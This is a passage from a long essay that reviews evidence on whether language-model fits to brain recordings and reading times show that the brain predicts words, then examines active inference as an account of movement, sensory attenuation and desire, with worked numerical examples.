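Other researchers looked for different kinds of prediction. Heilbron and colleagues (2022), as described in *Computational Models to Study Language Processing in the Human Brain* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-2 to estimate how surprising each word was in its speech sounds, part of speech and meaning. Brain responses varied with all three. In people listening to stories, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023) reported a hierarchy in which some brain areas predict further ahead than others. *On the Shape of Brainscores for Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) re-implemented their score and got low absolute values, which it takes as a sign that the models still differ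 considerably from brains. Noise could also explain low values, so they are weak evidence either way.

### Simpler explanations of a good score

Brain activity changes slowly, so two scans taken a few seconds apart tend to look alike whatever the person is reading. If a passage has four sentences about ice cream, a regression trained on the first, second and fourth can do fairly well when tested on the third just by treating it as similar to its neighbours. Leaving whole passages out of training avoids this problem, but Schrimpf and colleagues had left out sentences at random.

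To see how much difference this made, Feghhi and colleagues built a model that contained no information about language. It only represented sentences from the same passage as similar and those from different passages as unrelated. When sentences were left out at random, the model scored higher than GPT2-XL on the passages.

Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the test to all three datasets and 45 models. When they left out sentences at random, the language-free model accounted for over 80% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the passage data, over 50% in the sentence data and nearly 100% in the story data. When they instead left out whole passages, sentences or stories, the link between predicting words well and fitting the brain data well was no longer statistically significant among models that use context.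 Context-free word vectors still did worse than those models, and this gap had produced much of the apparent link.

The remaining scores also had fairly simple explanations. Hadidi and colleagues used each stimulus's position in the passage, sentence or story and, for the two fMRI datasets, its number of words. For the passages, they added GloVe word vectors. These features accounted for over 85% of what GPT2-XL explained in the passages, over 80% in the sentences and nearly 100% in the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these features improved the fit at only 3.4% of points in the passage data and 4.7% of electrodes in the sentence data.

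Position and word count alone accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained, so its good scores are weak evidence that its design is brain-like. Even with random weights, a network has a different internal pattern for each position in a text, and the sum of its activations over a sentence indicates the sentence's length.

But we can't simply subtract the effect of position, because it may partly reflect language processing. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this. They also point out that their three datasets are small, and that studies with more data and more natural stories often do find that better next-word predictors fit brain activity better. They reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and only one had split its data in the faulty way. *Open reviews*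 (2025), on the website of Samuel Nastase, who worked on the podcast study with Goldstein, accepts the criticism but says that it applies to "a particular thread of papers". That seems right, and the link may still exist even though the most cited evidence for it is unreliable.

Even a reliable link wouldn't show that the brain is trying to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, argue that language models fit brain recordings because they capture many kinds of facts about language. To predict what comes after "She licked the", it helps to represent that licking is an action and that the next word is probably a noun for something edible. Someone translating the sentence, or answering a question about it, would need the same information. The brain could therefore contain this information just because it understands the sentence.

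They back this up with a test inside a language model, where the representations that best predicted future words matched the brain less well than other representations did. That would be odd if the model and the brain matched mainly because both were predicting the next word.

### Brain activity before a word begins

Goldstein and colleagues' results from before a word begins are harder to explain away this way, because they seem to show the prediction itself. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, argue that the apparent prediction might come from the regression used to analyse the recordings rather than from the brain. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If the next word is "Holmes", the current one is probably "Sherlock". The regression can therefore use the vector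 for "Holmes" to infer the word the listener is hearing now, and predict her brain's response to that word.

Suppose the vector for one word correlates at 0.3 with the vector for the previous word, and the previous word's vector correlates at 0.2 with the brain's response to that previous word. The later word's vector will then correlate with the same response at about 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, even if the brain represents only the current word. With enough recordings, a correlation of that size is statistically significant.

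Schönmann and colleagues first replicated the finding with magnetic sensors outside the head, in three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. A word's vector could predict brain activity from before the word was heard, and it did so better for words that were easy to guess. They then ran the same analysis on the sound of the audiobook, which can't expect anything, and found both effects again.

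Goldstein and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had repeated their analysis without recurring pairs of words, and had also removed information about the previous word from each vector. Schönmann and colleagues found that neither correction eliminates the effects in the audio, and they got the same results with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used. Removing the dependence between words from the vectors isn't enough, because the sound still contains it, and so presumably does the brain's response to the sound.

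A second dataset came from 27 people who heard computer-generated speech with a manipulated rhythm. In that speech, words that were easy to guess had no advantage in the analysis of the sound or in the brain recordings. The smaller amount of data per person might explain this, but the result is also what one would expect if the effect came from the speech.

The best evidence from the podcast was that brain activity before a word matched GPT-2's guess even when the guess was wrong. But GPT-2 calculates every guess, right or wrong, from the preceding words, so the guess also carries information about what the listener has just heard. The match could therefore come at least partly from the brain's response to those earlier words rather than from prediction. This problem is even clearer for GPT-2's activations, which fitted brain activity up to four seconds before a word. Four seconds is about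 eleven words at the podcast's average speed, and activations that depend on context contain information about those words directly.

*Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024), which shares an author with the Schönmann paper, also concludes that brain activity before a word, when fitted in this way, does not reflect early activation of that word. Antonello's commentary on the debate, *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (2026), calls for experiments that intervene on causes, because encoding models measure only correlations.

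People may still predict words. Schönmann and colleagues think there is a lot of evidence that language processing is predictive, mostly from responses after a word has begun, such as those Heilbron and colleagues measured. That evidence is less direct, because a surprising word may also be harder to fit into the sentence once it has arrived. Schönmann and colleagues suggest that future studies check whether brain activity contains more information about the next word than the speech itself does. If it does, that would be much better evidence of prediction.

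### Newer comparisons

AlKhamissi (2025) followed eight LLMs through their training. Over the first two billion tokens, the match between their activations and brain recordings improved in close step with their success at predicting the next word. This relationship weakened as training continued to about 300 billion tokens, by which time the models had passed human proficiency. If brains and LLMs matched because both predict words, one might expect the match to keep improving as the LLMs got better at it. Most of the resemblance may therefore come from what an LLM learns early.

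Some newer results support a real resemblance. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that correlations between LLMs and fMRI recordings persist after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity, and that they are specific to models trained on human language. This counts against the idea that any sufficiently large set of numbers would fit brain recordings, but it doesn't show which features of language produce the match.

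*Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that language models fit brain responses least well when those responses involved social and emotional understanding or physical common sense. Further training GPT2-XL on those subjects improved the fit, so the resemblance in this case depended at least partly on what the model had learned about.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most sceptical recent result. Jia required a language model to beat strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain and another, and come reasonably close to the reliability of the brain recordings. Removing a particular mechanism from the model's activations also had to harm the matching brain predictions specifically. None of the 146 cases Jia assessed passed any of these tests.

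The procedure could detect an artificial signal Jia had planted, so passing is possible, but it may still be too strict for some data. In one of the three main datasets, recordings from one person's brain didn't pass as a model of another person's, so we can learn very little from a language model's failure there.

### What slows readers down

Reading speed lets us compare human and machine prediction without brain recordings. The loss for a word, −ln *p*, is called "surprisal" in this field, and Wang and colleagues report that people consistently read more slowly when it is higher. This is good evidence that readers are sensitive to how likely a word is, and it is what we would expect if they were partly prepared for likely words.

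However, Oh and Schuler (2023) found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* that the larger models in several families predicted text better but matched reading times worse. They suggest that large models memorize too much of their training text. Suppose an article gives the full name of an obscure politician. After his first name, a large model might assign his surname a probability of 0.9, for a surprisal of about 0.1. A reader who has never heard of him might assign it 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.9, and slow down. AlKhamissi's results suggest something similar about brain recordings, where extra ability also seems to stop making a model more human-like.

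Surprisal also misses some of what makes a sentence difficult. Someone reading "While Ahmed ate the ice cream melted" will probably think Ahmed was eating the ice cream, and have to start again at "melted". According to studies that *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* cites, language models' surprisal systematically underestimates how hard such sentences are, and fails to predict which kinds are hardest. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* notes that surprisal can account for many effects on the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, but predicts too large an effect in some cases and too small a one in others. Apparently, a single measure of surprise leaves out some of the work readers have to do, such as revising what they thought a sentence meant.

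Similar timing can also come from different processes. De Varda and colleagues found that the more tokens a reasoning model writes before answering a problem, the longer people tend to spend on it. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, reply that this doesn't show a shared cause. Adding longer numbers, for example, takes more steps by almost any method, so a person and a machine could both take longer even if they work in quite different ways.

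### How much language a child needs

An LLM needs far more words than a child does to learn language. A child who hears 30,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of ten. A model trained on ten trillion words gets about 90,000 times as many. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) also puts the gap at four or five orders of magnitude. He suggests that children may make up the difference through what they already know, their other senses, and their interactions with people.

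*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that LLMs and children learn from different kinds of language, as well as different amounts. According to the review *Linguistics and human brain*, LLMs learn mostly from standardised written text, with relatively little of the spoken language that a child hears.

The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on no more than 100 million words, to find out how much of the gap better methods could close. In its first round, in 2023, changes to the network's design helped considerably, but giving the model simple text before difficult text, which might seem closer to how parents talk to children, mostly didn't help.

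Another result appears to connect the data gap with the brain recordings, but it provides little evidence about how children learn. Hosseini and colleagues reported that models similar to GPT-2 get high brain scores on the passage data even after training on a realistic amount of language for a child. However, they too left out sentences at random, and Hadidi and colleagues showed that a model trained on no text does about as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL under those conditions.

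The data gap is evidence against the claim that children learn language just as LLMs do. It matters less for Alexander's analogy, in which the brain predicts sights, sounds and touch as well as words, because a word count leaves out most of the data a child could learn from. Evolution may also give children a better starting point, which his scheme places in the top row of the table.

The brain may also learn more efficiently from its errors, perhaps through something like prospective configuration, in which activity changes before the synapses do. Nobody knows how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

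### From similar representations to similar learning

Brain scores compare what two systems represent after learning, so they can't show whether the systems learned in the same way. Different kinds of learning can lead to similar representations when the subject matter is the same. For example, if one person knows a city from walking around it and another from studying a map, they might closely agree on how far the station is from the cathedral, and we couldn't tell from their answers who had done the walking.

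Wang and colleagues cite Guest and Martin's argument that a model that works as the brain does should predict the brain's activity, but need not work that way just because it predicts the activity. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this problem with computer vision. They fitted twenty models to 4.5 million human judgements about objects, used each model to generate artificial judgements, and then checked which model fitted these best. Sometimes it was not the model that had generated them. Harel (2025), also working outside language, found that several encoding models worked about equally well under the conditions they had trained on, but none worked under new ones.

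Comparing a network with the brain is harder for language than for vision. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* explains that vision researchers already knew the rough order in which brain areas process an image, so they could check whether a network's layers followed the same order. The stages of language processing are not understood well enough for a similar check.

Similar representations are still useful evidence of what the brain represents. Unlike GloVe, GPT-2 can represent a "shot" with a camera differently from a "shot" at a bar. If that distinction improves the fit to brain recordings after researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, the brain probably represents it too. To find out how the brain learned it, researchers need to see what changes after an error, preferably one they caused. The experiments on mismatches in mice and on brain tissue that learns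 to predict patterns therefore support the second row of Alexander's table more directly than brain scores do, but they don't show that people learn language mainly by predicting the next word.

Even if Alexander is right about that row, and brains and LLMs build their models of the world in much the same way, Steven Byrnes could still be right that they act differently. One of Alexander's examples is a tiger, which people learn about by predicting its roar, its pounce and the pain of its bite. An LLM that has learned to predict stories about tigers can write the next sentence, in which the hero runs away. A person who predicts the bite has to send commands to her legs, and something has to make her run, because her prediction would also be correct if she stood still and got hurt.

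## Movement as a prediction the body fulfils

According to active inference, an agent acts to make its predictions come true. This theory of action is built on the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that we can describe anything that keeps itself in existence as minimising a bound on surprise. A person who expects a tiger to bite her still has to get her legs moving, and in this theory a second prediction, of how her legs will feel as she runs, could move them.

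*Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) proposes that the motor cortex sends predictions rather than the commands to muscles that most textbooks describe. These are predictions of proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how stretched the muscles are. Reflexes in the spinal cord then move the limb until it feels as predicted.

### From an expected angle to a moving arm

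Suppose a woman reaches for a mug. Her elbow is bent by 30 degrees, and it will be bent by 90 when her hand gets there.

1. Her brain expects her hand to be on the mug, and works out how her arm would feel in that position. Part of the answer is "elbow at 90 degrees".
2. Her motor cortex sends this prediction to the spinal cord, in the form of how stretched each muscle should be.
3. Sensors in her biceps, called muscle spindles, fire more when the muscle is longer. At 30 degrees the biceps is longer than it would be at 90, so they fire more than predicted.
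4. The difference excites the motor neurons in her spinal cord that make the biceps contract.
5. The biceps shortens and the elbow bends, so the spindles fire less. At 90 degrees their firing matches the prediction, and no error is left to drive the arm further.

The knee-jerk reflex uses the same sort of circuit. A doctor's tap stretches a muscle, its spindles fire more than predicted, and the leg kicks. The spinal cord responds in the same way whether the error comes from a change in the sensation, as it does here, or from a change in the prediction, as in the reach.

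Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, write the rule for action as

*ȧ* = −∂*F*/∂*a* = −(∂*s*/∂*a*) ξ

where *a* is the action, *ȧ* is how fast it changes, *F* is the free energy and *s* is the sensory signal. ξ is the prediction error weighted by its precision, as in predictive coding. The first half of the equation means that action always changes in the direction that lowers free energy. The second half follows because moving can't alter the prediction directly, so it can only lower free energy by altering what the senses report.

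Suppose that in the reach, one unit of action bends the elbow by one degree and the precision is 1. At the start, ξ is 30 − 90 = −60, so the action increases. If each step corrects half the error, the elbow moves from 30 degrees to 60, 75 and 82.5, and the free energy (half the squared error, leaving out the constant) falls from 1,800 to 450, 113 and 28. The brain could also remove the error by changing its prediction from 90 degrees to 30, which would be perception instead of action.

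The reflex turns a brain's prediction into an act, as the sampler does with an LLM's. But an LLM predicts a token that doesn't exist yet, so nothing contradicts its prediction. The woman's prediction that her elbow is at 90 degrees is false when she makes it, and signals from her muscles contradict it.

### Commands, costs and what would tell the theories apart

In the standard account, the brain sends commands to the muscles. The woman wants her hand on the mug, and an inverse model computes which muscles to contract and how hard. A copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts how the movement will feel, so the brain doesn't have to wait for slow feedback from the arm. Many different commands would get her hand to the mug. In optimal control, the leading version of this account, the brain picks the command that minimises some quantity, such as effort.

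Active inference keeps the forward model but has no inverse model in the cortex, and it replaces the separate cost function with an expectation about the path of the hand. The spinal cord does the only remaining inversion. Adams and colleagues point out that this inversion is almost trivial, because contracting a stretched muscle is enough to change the signal from it.

*Embodied skillful performance*, a philosophical paper on skilled action, argues that this only appears to solve the hardest part of the problem. The objection seems right, at least for the step from the mug to the muscles. The woman could hold the mug with her elbow high or low, and her brain has to settle on one posture before it can predict how stretched her biceps will be. So Steven Byrnes's point about imitation still applies. Even if the brain moves muscles by predicting sensations rather than by issuing commands, it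 still has to translate the sight of a hand on a mug into something its own muscles can do.

The idea that the brain specifies a result and leaves the rest to reflexes is more than half a century old. An early version, the servo hypothesis, failed partly because experiments showed that the stretch reflex is too weak to produce a large force from a small error. Adams and colleagues answer that the cortex also adjusts the reflex's strength, by predicting how precise the error will be. They note that neurons running directly from the cortex to motor neurons have their greatest effect in the small muscles of the hand, where the stretch reflex is weakest. They propose that these neurons mainly adjust precision, but no experiment they cite shows this directly.

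The two accounts lead to some different predictions. A command to contract the biceps should contract it wherever the arm is, whereas a prediction of a posture should activate different muscles depending on where the arm starts. Electrically stimulating one point in a monkey's motor cortex activated either the biceps or the triceps, depending on how bent the arm was. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place from any starting position, as expected if the cortex specifies a destination. But such stimulation is unnatural, and some researchers think it overrides the cortex's normal output. In people, the effect of a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex on the wrist muscles also depends on the wrist's position, although signals from the wrist might already have changed how the cortex responded to the pulse.

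Most of the evidence in the paper is anatomical. In the visual system, upward connections in the hierarchy tend to drive their targets, making them fire, while downward ones tend to modulate them, changing how they respond to other input. The motor cortex's downward connections should modulate their targets if they carry predictions, and drive them if they carry commands. In one experiment on monkeys, electrically stimulating a sensory area produced responses in 90% of the neurons recorded in the motor cortex. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is higher in the hierarchy, produced responses in only 30%, even though it has more neurons that connect to the motor cortex.

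One finding doesn't fit this pattern. Downward connections in sensory systems start mostly in the deep layers of the cortex, but in the motor system both upward and downward connections start mainly in layer 3, an upper layer. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the exception but reply that upward connections still start in the upper layers more often than downward ones do, which is a looser test than the one they began with. Their theory also allows downward connections to be partly driving, so a mixed result counts in its favour. The anatomy fits active inference fairly well, but it doesn't show what the signals mean.

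### Why the brain has to ignore a motionless arm

If the woman's brain gives full weight to the evidence from her arm, it will estimate that the arm is at 30 degrees and drop the prediction that was supposed to move the arm. Suppose her brain averages the expected 90 degrees and the sensed 30, weighting each by its precision. If the evidence is three times as precise as the expectation, the estimate is 45 degrees. Her motor cortex then predicts 45, and the error that moves the arm is 15 degrees instead of 60. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the evidence, the estimate is 84 degrees and the error is 54.

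The theory therefore requires the brain to reduce the precision of the evidence during a movement. Brown and colleagues simulated an agent that briefly expected to produce a force. The agent produced the force when they reduced the precision by a large amount. With a much smaller reduction, it concluded with confidence that nothing was happening, and its action was strongly suppressed. They suggest that this may be why athletes sometimes "choke" when they think too hard about how they are moving, since attention would increase the precision of the evidence.

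The weight given to the body's signals can't be reduced everywhere, because the reflex needs a strong error signal to move the arm. Adams and colleagues propose that the body's signals are compared with predictions in two places. In the spinal cord the error causes movement, while in the brain a second error updates what the person perceives. Different mechanisms set the weight of each error, so the brain could discount the signals that the arm is still while the spinal cord continues to respond to them.

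People do perceive some things less while they move. *Reframing the lived experience of persistent dizziness*, a 2026 paper that restates the requirement, notes, for example, that we don't see the world sweep past each time we shift our gaze. Researchers call this kind of effect sensory attenuation, and the best-known way to measure it uses a finger.

### Pressing on your own finger

In 2003, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had a motor push a lever down on a person's left index finger, then asked the person to reproduce the force. Sometimes the person pressed on the lever with their right index finger, and sometimes they used that finger to adjust a device that controlled the motor. People consistently pressed too hard with their own finger but got much closer to the right force with the device, according to *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess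 variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025). The original force was the same in both cases, so the push from their own finger must have felt weaker.

Valè and colleagues analysed new and existing data on the same task. In one dataset of about 120 people, the force people produced by pressing was on average 1.61 times the force they produced with a slider. The ratio was 1.97 in older people and 1.45 in young adults. It was 1.37 in 19 patients with schizophrenia and 1.71 in 19 people of similar age without it, so the patients reproduced the force more accurately.

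In the standard explanation, a forward model predicts the touch from the motor command and the brain weakens the predicted sensation. Brown and colleagues instead propose that a person who presses on her own finger has to reduce the precision of her sense of touch in order to move at all, so she is less sure how hard the push is. Brown and colleagues assume that people report the lower end of the range they are 90% sure contains the force. Suppose an outside push and her own push both seem to be about 3 newtons, give or take 0.2 for the outside push and 1 for her own. She would report the outside push as 2.8 and her own as 2, and would press harder to make up the difference.

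With this assumption, the simulation closely reproduced the published results. It also suggested an explanation for schizophrenia. If the brain can't discount the evidence, it can still move by making its expectations extremely precise. The simulated agent that did this perceived the force accurately but wrongly concluded that something else was pushing back against its finger. Some patients do believe that outside forces control their movements. However, a simulation built to show such a pattern is weak evidence that patients' brains work this way.

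Valè and colleagues object that the assumption about the lower end of the range is ad hoc and conflicts with other research on perception, where less certain sensations don't generally seem weaker. They also point out that the simulation reversed the order of the real task. It generated a force through the agent's own action, then set an external force to match, whereas people feel the external force first and have to remember it.

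Another difficulty is that the theory requires the brain to discount evidence that the *moving* finger is still, but the experiment measures what people feel in the other finger, which is only being pressed on. Valè and colleagues distinguish this attenuation from gating, a general loss of sensitivity in a moving body part. Gating affects even touches that can't be predicted from the movement, such as those an experimenter applies. It is much closer to the effect active inference requires, and Brown and colleagues cite it as evidence against the standard account, since a forward model couldn't predict the experimenter's touch. They also cite reduced sensitivity up to 400 milliseconds before a movement starts. But if gating and attenuation are separate mechanisms, as several studies suggest, the standard account could be right about the pressed finger and active inference right about the moving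 one.

Other results fit a specific prediction better than a general reduction in precision. In an experiment that Valè and colleagues reanalysed, the equipment passed on half, all or double the force of the pressing finger. People adjusted how hard they pressed, so the pressing force varied about fourfold while the force on the passive finger stayed roughly the same. The estimated attenuation barely changed, at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.19. Attenuation therefore seems to depend on the touch people expect to feel, not on how hard they press. Brown and colleagues' simulated model has only one self-generated force, so it can't separate the effects of expected touch and pressing force. *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* (2025) also describes attenuation as weakening when the touch comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

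Sensory attenuation is not fully reliable. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation* (2025) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which people perceived self-generated sounds as weaker but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, not self-generated touch. Attenuation of touch may depend on the set-up, as it does when people use a slider instead of a finger. The result would be surprising if movement always required attenuation in every sense that registers the movement, but it does not directly test the narrower claim that movement only requires the brain to discount proprioception from the moving limb.

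### The hand and the mug

Yon and colleagues think that discounting the evidence creates a deeper problem. For the prediction "my hand is on the mug" to serve as a desire, the brain has to discount evidence that the hand is somewhere else, so the prediction can't also serve as a belief about where the hand is. In their example, no single state can be both a person's belief that her hand is hanging at her side and her wish to hold the mug. If the brain had only one state, it would have to stop perceiving the arm until the movement was over.

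People clearly don't do this. If something knocks the woman's arm off course halfway to the mug, she can correct it before she gets there. To do that, she needs to know at the same time where her hand is and where it is supposed to go.

The natural reply is that different levels of the brain's hierarchy can hold different predictions. Adams and colleagues suggest that the sensory cortex models the body's current state while the motor cortex models the intended one. After a disturbance such as a stumble or an unexpectedly heavy load, the motor cortex keeps the same end state and quickly sends out new predictions for the steps in between. After the knock, the woman's sensory cortex would register that her hand is too far to the left, and her motor cortex would predict a new path to the same mug.

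This would work only if the brain still receives evidence about her hand, some of which could come from vision. *Enacting Proprioceptive Predictions in the Rubber Hand Illusion* notes that vision is usually more precise than proprioception about where a hand is, which is why people can come to feel that a visible fake hand is their own. The brain could therefore discount the feeling of a motionless arm and still use vision to track the hand.

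Vision can't be the full explanation, because the motor cortex also responds within a fraction of a second to an unexpected force on the wrist, so some proprioceptive evidence must get through too. Evidence with reduced precision can still have some influence, and in Brown and colleagues' simulation the agent's estimate of its own force remained accurate while it moved. But nothing interfered with that movement, so an agent that just believed its own prediction would have been equally accurate. A better test would be to push the simulated arm off course and check whether a single setting of the precisions lets the agent start moving, detect the push and correct for it.

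Even if the reply passes that test, it requires dropping part of what some proponents claim. The prediction in the sensory cortex changes with the evidence, while the one in the motor cortex persists until the arm makes it true. By Michael Smith's test, the first works like a belief and the second like a desire. Both may be predictions, and the brain may encode them in the same way, but they have different functions. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the hierarchy may not separate belief from desire, and object only to the claim that no level does. The reply seems consistent with their view.

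### Where the expected movement comes from

If this account of movement is right, expecting one's own movement can cause it, with no separate command. That would make people more like LLMs than Byrnes's argument suggests, though only for predictions about their own muscles. The woman on the bench can't move Ahmed's leg by expecting him to step forward, and she has to expect it without moving her own. In Adams and colleagues' handwriting simulation, the same internal pattern produced a movement and recognised it in somebody else, so something else has to determine whether the pattern moves the body. Precision could do this, if the brain ignores prediction errors from its own limbs while watching someone else.

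The account doesn't explain why the brain predicts one movement and not another. Adams and colleagues set this question aside, saying only that some of the predictions are innate and most are learned. Learning from evidence wouldn't always supply a useful prediction. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of a shower that is much too hot. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is burning you, and a good scientist would accept it. To get you to turn the tap, your brain has to treat that hypothesis as extremely unlikely and keep the one in which you are comfortable. Once it predicts the feeling of your hand turning the tap, reflexes can produce the movement, but they would work just as well to keep you still if it predicted that you would stand still.

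## Whether wanting can be a kind of expecting

The best-known objection to the idea that brains work entirely by avoiding surprise is the dark room problem. A dark, silent room is about as predictable as a place can be, so a creature that only had to keep its prediction errors small could stay in one until it starved. Real animals leave to find food, and often just to look around. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, an essay on the textbook of that name, quotes a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that if the aim were really to reduce surprise, we would go into a dark room and come out as little as possible.

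### What makes a dark room surprising

The standard answer depends on what "surprise" means. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) distinguish how much an animal's sensations vary from how improbable they are under its own model. Suppose the model gives a minute of darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the other 0.99 equally among twenty outdoor scenes. Outdoors, the animal never knows which scene is next, but each has a surprise of −ln 0.0495, or about 3.0. In the dark room, every minute is the same, but each has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. An animal with this model would keep its surprise lower by staying outside.

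Other animals may have different models from humans. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018) point out in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* that humans don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might.

This answer removes the contradiction, but it relies entirely on the animal's model to explain the behavior. If our only evidence that an animal expects light is that it leaves dark rooms, we can't use the expectation to explain why it leaves. Some expectations have better support. For example, a human body only works properly at around 37°C, and we can find that out without watching what people do when they are cold.

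The example also depends on the 0.01 staying fixed. An animal that learned from evidence in the ordinary way would soon come to expect the dark, and after a day in the room, another minute there would hardly surprise it. So the animal must have some expectations that experience can't easily change.

### Optimistic priors

Proponents call this kind of expectation an optimistic prior, meaning a firmly held prediction that one will be in a good state, which takes the place of a desire. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark used the idea in 2020 to answer the dark room problem. In their answer, an animal in the room expects to have a full stomach. As it gets hungry, signals from its stomach contradict this expectation, and because it won't give the expectation up, it can remove the error only by leaving to eat. Yon and colleagues quote the three as writing that "there is no essential difference between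 goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to the word "optimistic". An animal that sought out dark rooms would also expect to end up in its usual state, and nobody would call that optimism. So an outcome isn't good for an animal just because the animal firmly expects it. Evolution may have given most animals firm expectations of things that keep them alive, but then the theory relies on evolution to determine what is good.

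Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call this version of the theory "optimistic predictive processing". They point out that its agents have to be wrong about the world in two ways. The agents expect to be warm and full when they aren't, and they expect to live in a place that can keep them that way, although many places are cold or have no food.

Junker and colleagues also describe a 2009 simulation by Friston and two others, in which the optimism came from a demonstration. The agent first watched the correct sequence of events but could not intervene. Then the modellers let it act, and it made its sensations match the ones it had learned to expect. This is close to behavioural cloning and has the same weakness, since an agent that had watched a failure would presumably have reproduced it.

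The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a subtler version in 2020. As Junker and colleagues explain it, a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way, and its precision determines how strongly it motivates. The woman who wants an ice cream predicts its taste with high precision, and the prediction is false until she takes a bite.

Something then has to set the precision. If the woman's prediction of an ice cream becomes more precise because she would like one, the theory has used a desire to explain a desire. Junker and colleagues say that proponents need to explain how precision changes without an inner agent adjusting it. Under the theory's own principles, the changes would also have to follow from evidence as probability theory requires.

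### Klein's contaminated water

The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2020 that optimistic priors can't explain both action and learning. Junker and colleagues explain his argument using the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water".

This prediction can only make someone drink if it persists despite evidence against it. Suppose a hiker's water bottle has been empty for several hours. If she learned from those hours in the ordinary way, she would start to conclude that she goes without water when thirsty, so this evidence must not change her prediction. But if she then reaches a stream and learns that the water is contaminated, her prediction ought to change at once.

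The hiker's prediction could include the exception, as in "unless the water is contaminated, I drink when I am thirsty". But she would also need exceptions for water that belongs to somebody else, for the morning before an operation, and so on. Ten such yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations. Klein finds it implausible that anyone's beliefs are this complicated, or that animals are born with expectations for nearly every situation. It is simpler to suppose that the hiker has desires as well as beliefs. When she learns about the contamination, she stops wanting to drink from the stream, and her other beliefs can stay the same. Klein builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that any set of values can go with any set of beliefs.

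However, the contaminated water is an imperfect example, because the hiker still wants to quench her thirst and stay well. She has only learned that drinking here would make her ill. A proponent could therefore say that a few predictions about the body, such as being healthy and having enough water, resist change, while all the others change with the evidence. Klein's argument works better when a basic preference changes, as when someone stops liking sweet things.

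Junker and colleagues also object that predictions alone seem unable to break ties. If a donkey stands exactly between two equally good bales of hay, has only predictions to guide it, and predicts eating each bale with the same precision, it seems to have no way to choose. They reject the suggestion that random noise in the brain could make the choice, because the two options would then no longer be equal. That reason seems inadequate, because an LLM's sampler can choose between two equally probable tokens without making either more probable, and a donkey's brain might do something similar.

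The reply to Klein does raise a problem. If the hiker's prediction that she will drink depends on what drinking would lead to, her brain needs some way to compare drinking with walking on. Optimistic priors don't provide one, but a newer version of active inference does.

### Scoring a plan

In 2015 Friston and colleagues introduced expected free energy, a score for plans. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines it as the total free energy that an agent expects to incur if it follows a given sequence of actions. The agent favours plans with low scores. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, divide the score into two terms:

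*G*(π) = −E[ln *p̃*(*o*)] − E[KL[*q*(*x* | *o*) ‖ *q*(*x* | π)]]

Here π is the plan, *o* is what the agent will observe, and *x* is the hidden state of the world. E means an average over everything the agent thinks might happen if it follows the plan.

The first term contains *p̃*(*o*), the probability that the agent's preferences assign to an outcome. This term is small when the plan will probably lead to outcomes the agent prefers. The second term measures the information the agent expects to gain, by comparing what it would believe about the world after seeing the outcome with what it would have believed without seeing it. Because of the minus sign, a plan gets a better score if the agent expects to learn more from it.

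Suppose a rat can turn left or right in a maze. Its preferences give food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. It predicts that it will find food with a probability of 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right. Suppose also, for now, that it has nothing to learn in either arm. The averages of ln *p̃*(*o*) are then

left: 0.2 × ln 0.9 + 0.8 × ln 0.1 ≈ −1.86

right: 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.98

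The minus sign in the formula turns these into expected free energies of 1.86 and 0.98, so the rat goes right. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) explains that the standard scheme gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−*G*), which makes the rat's probability of going right about 0.71. The agent then either takes the most probable action or draws one at random.

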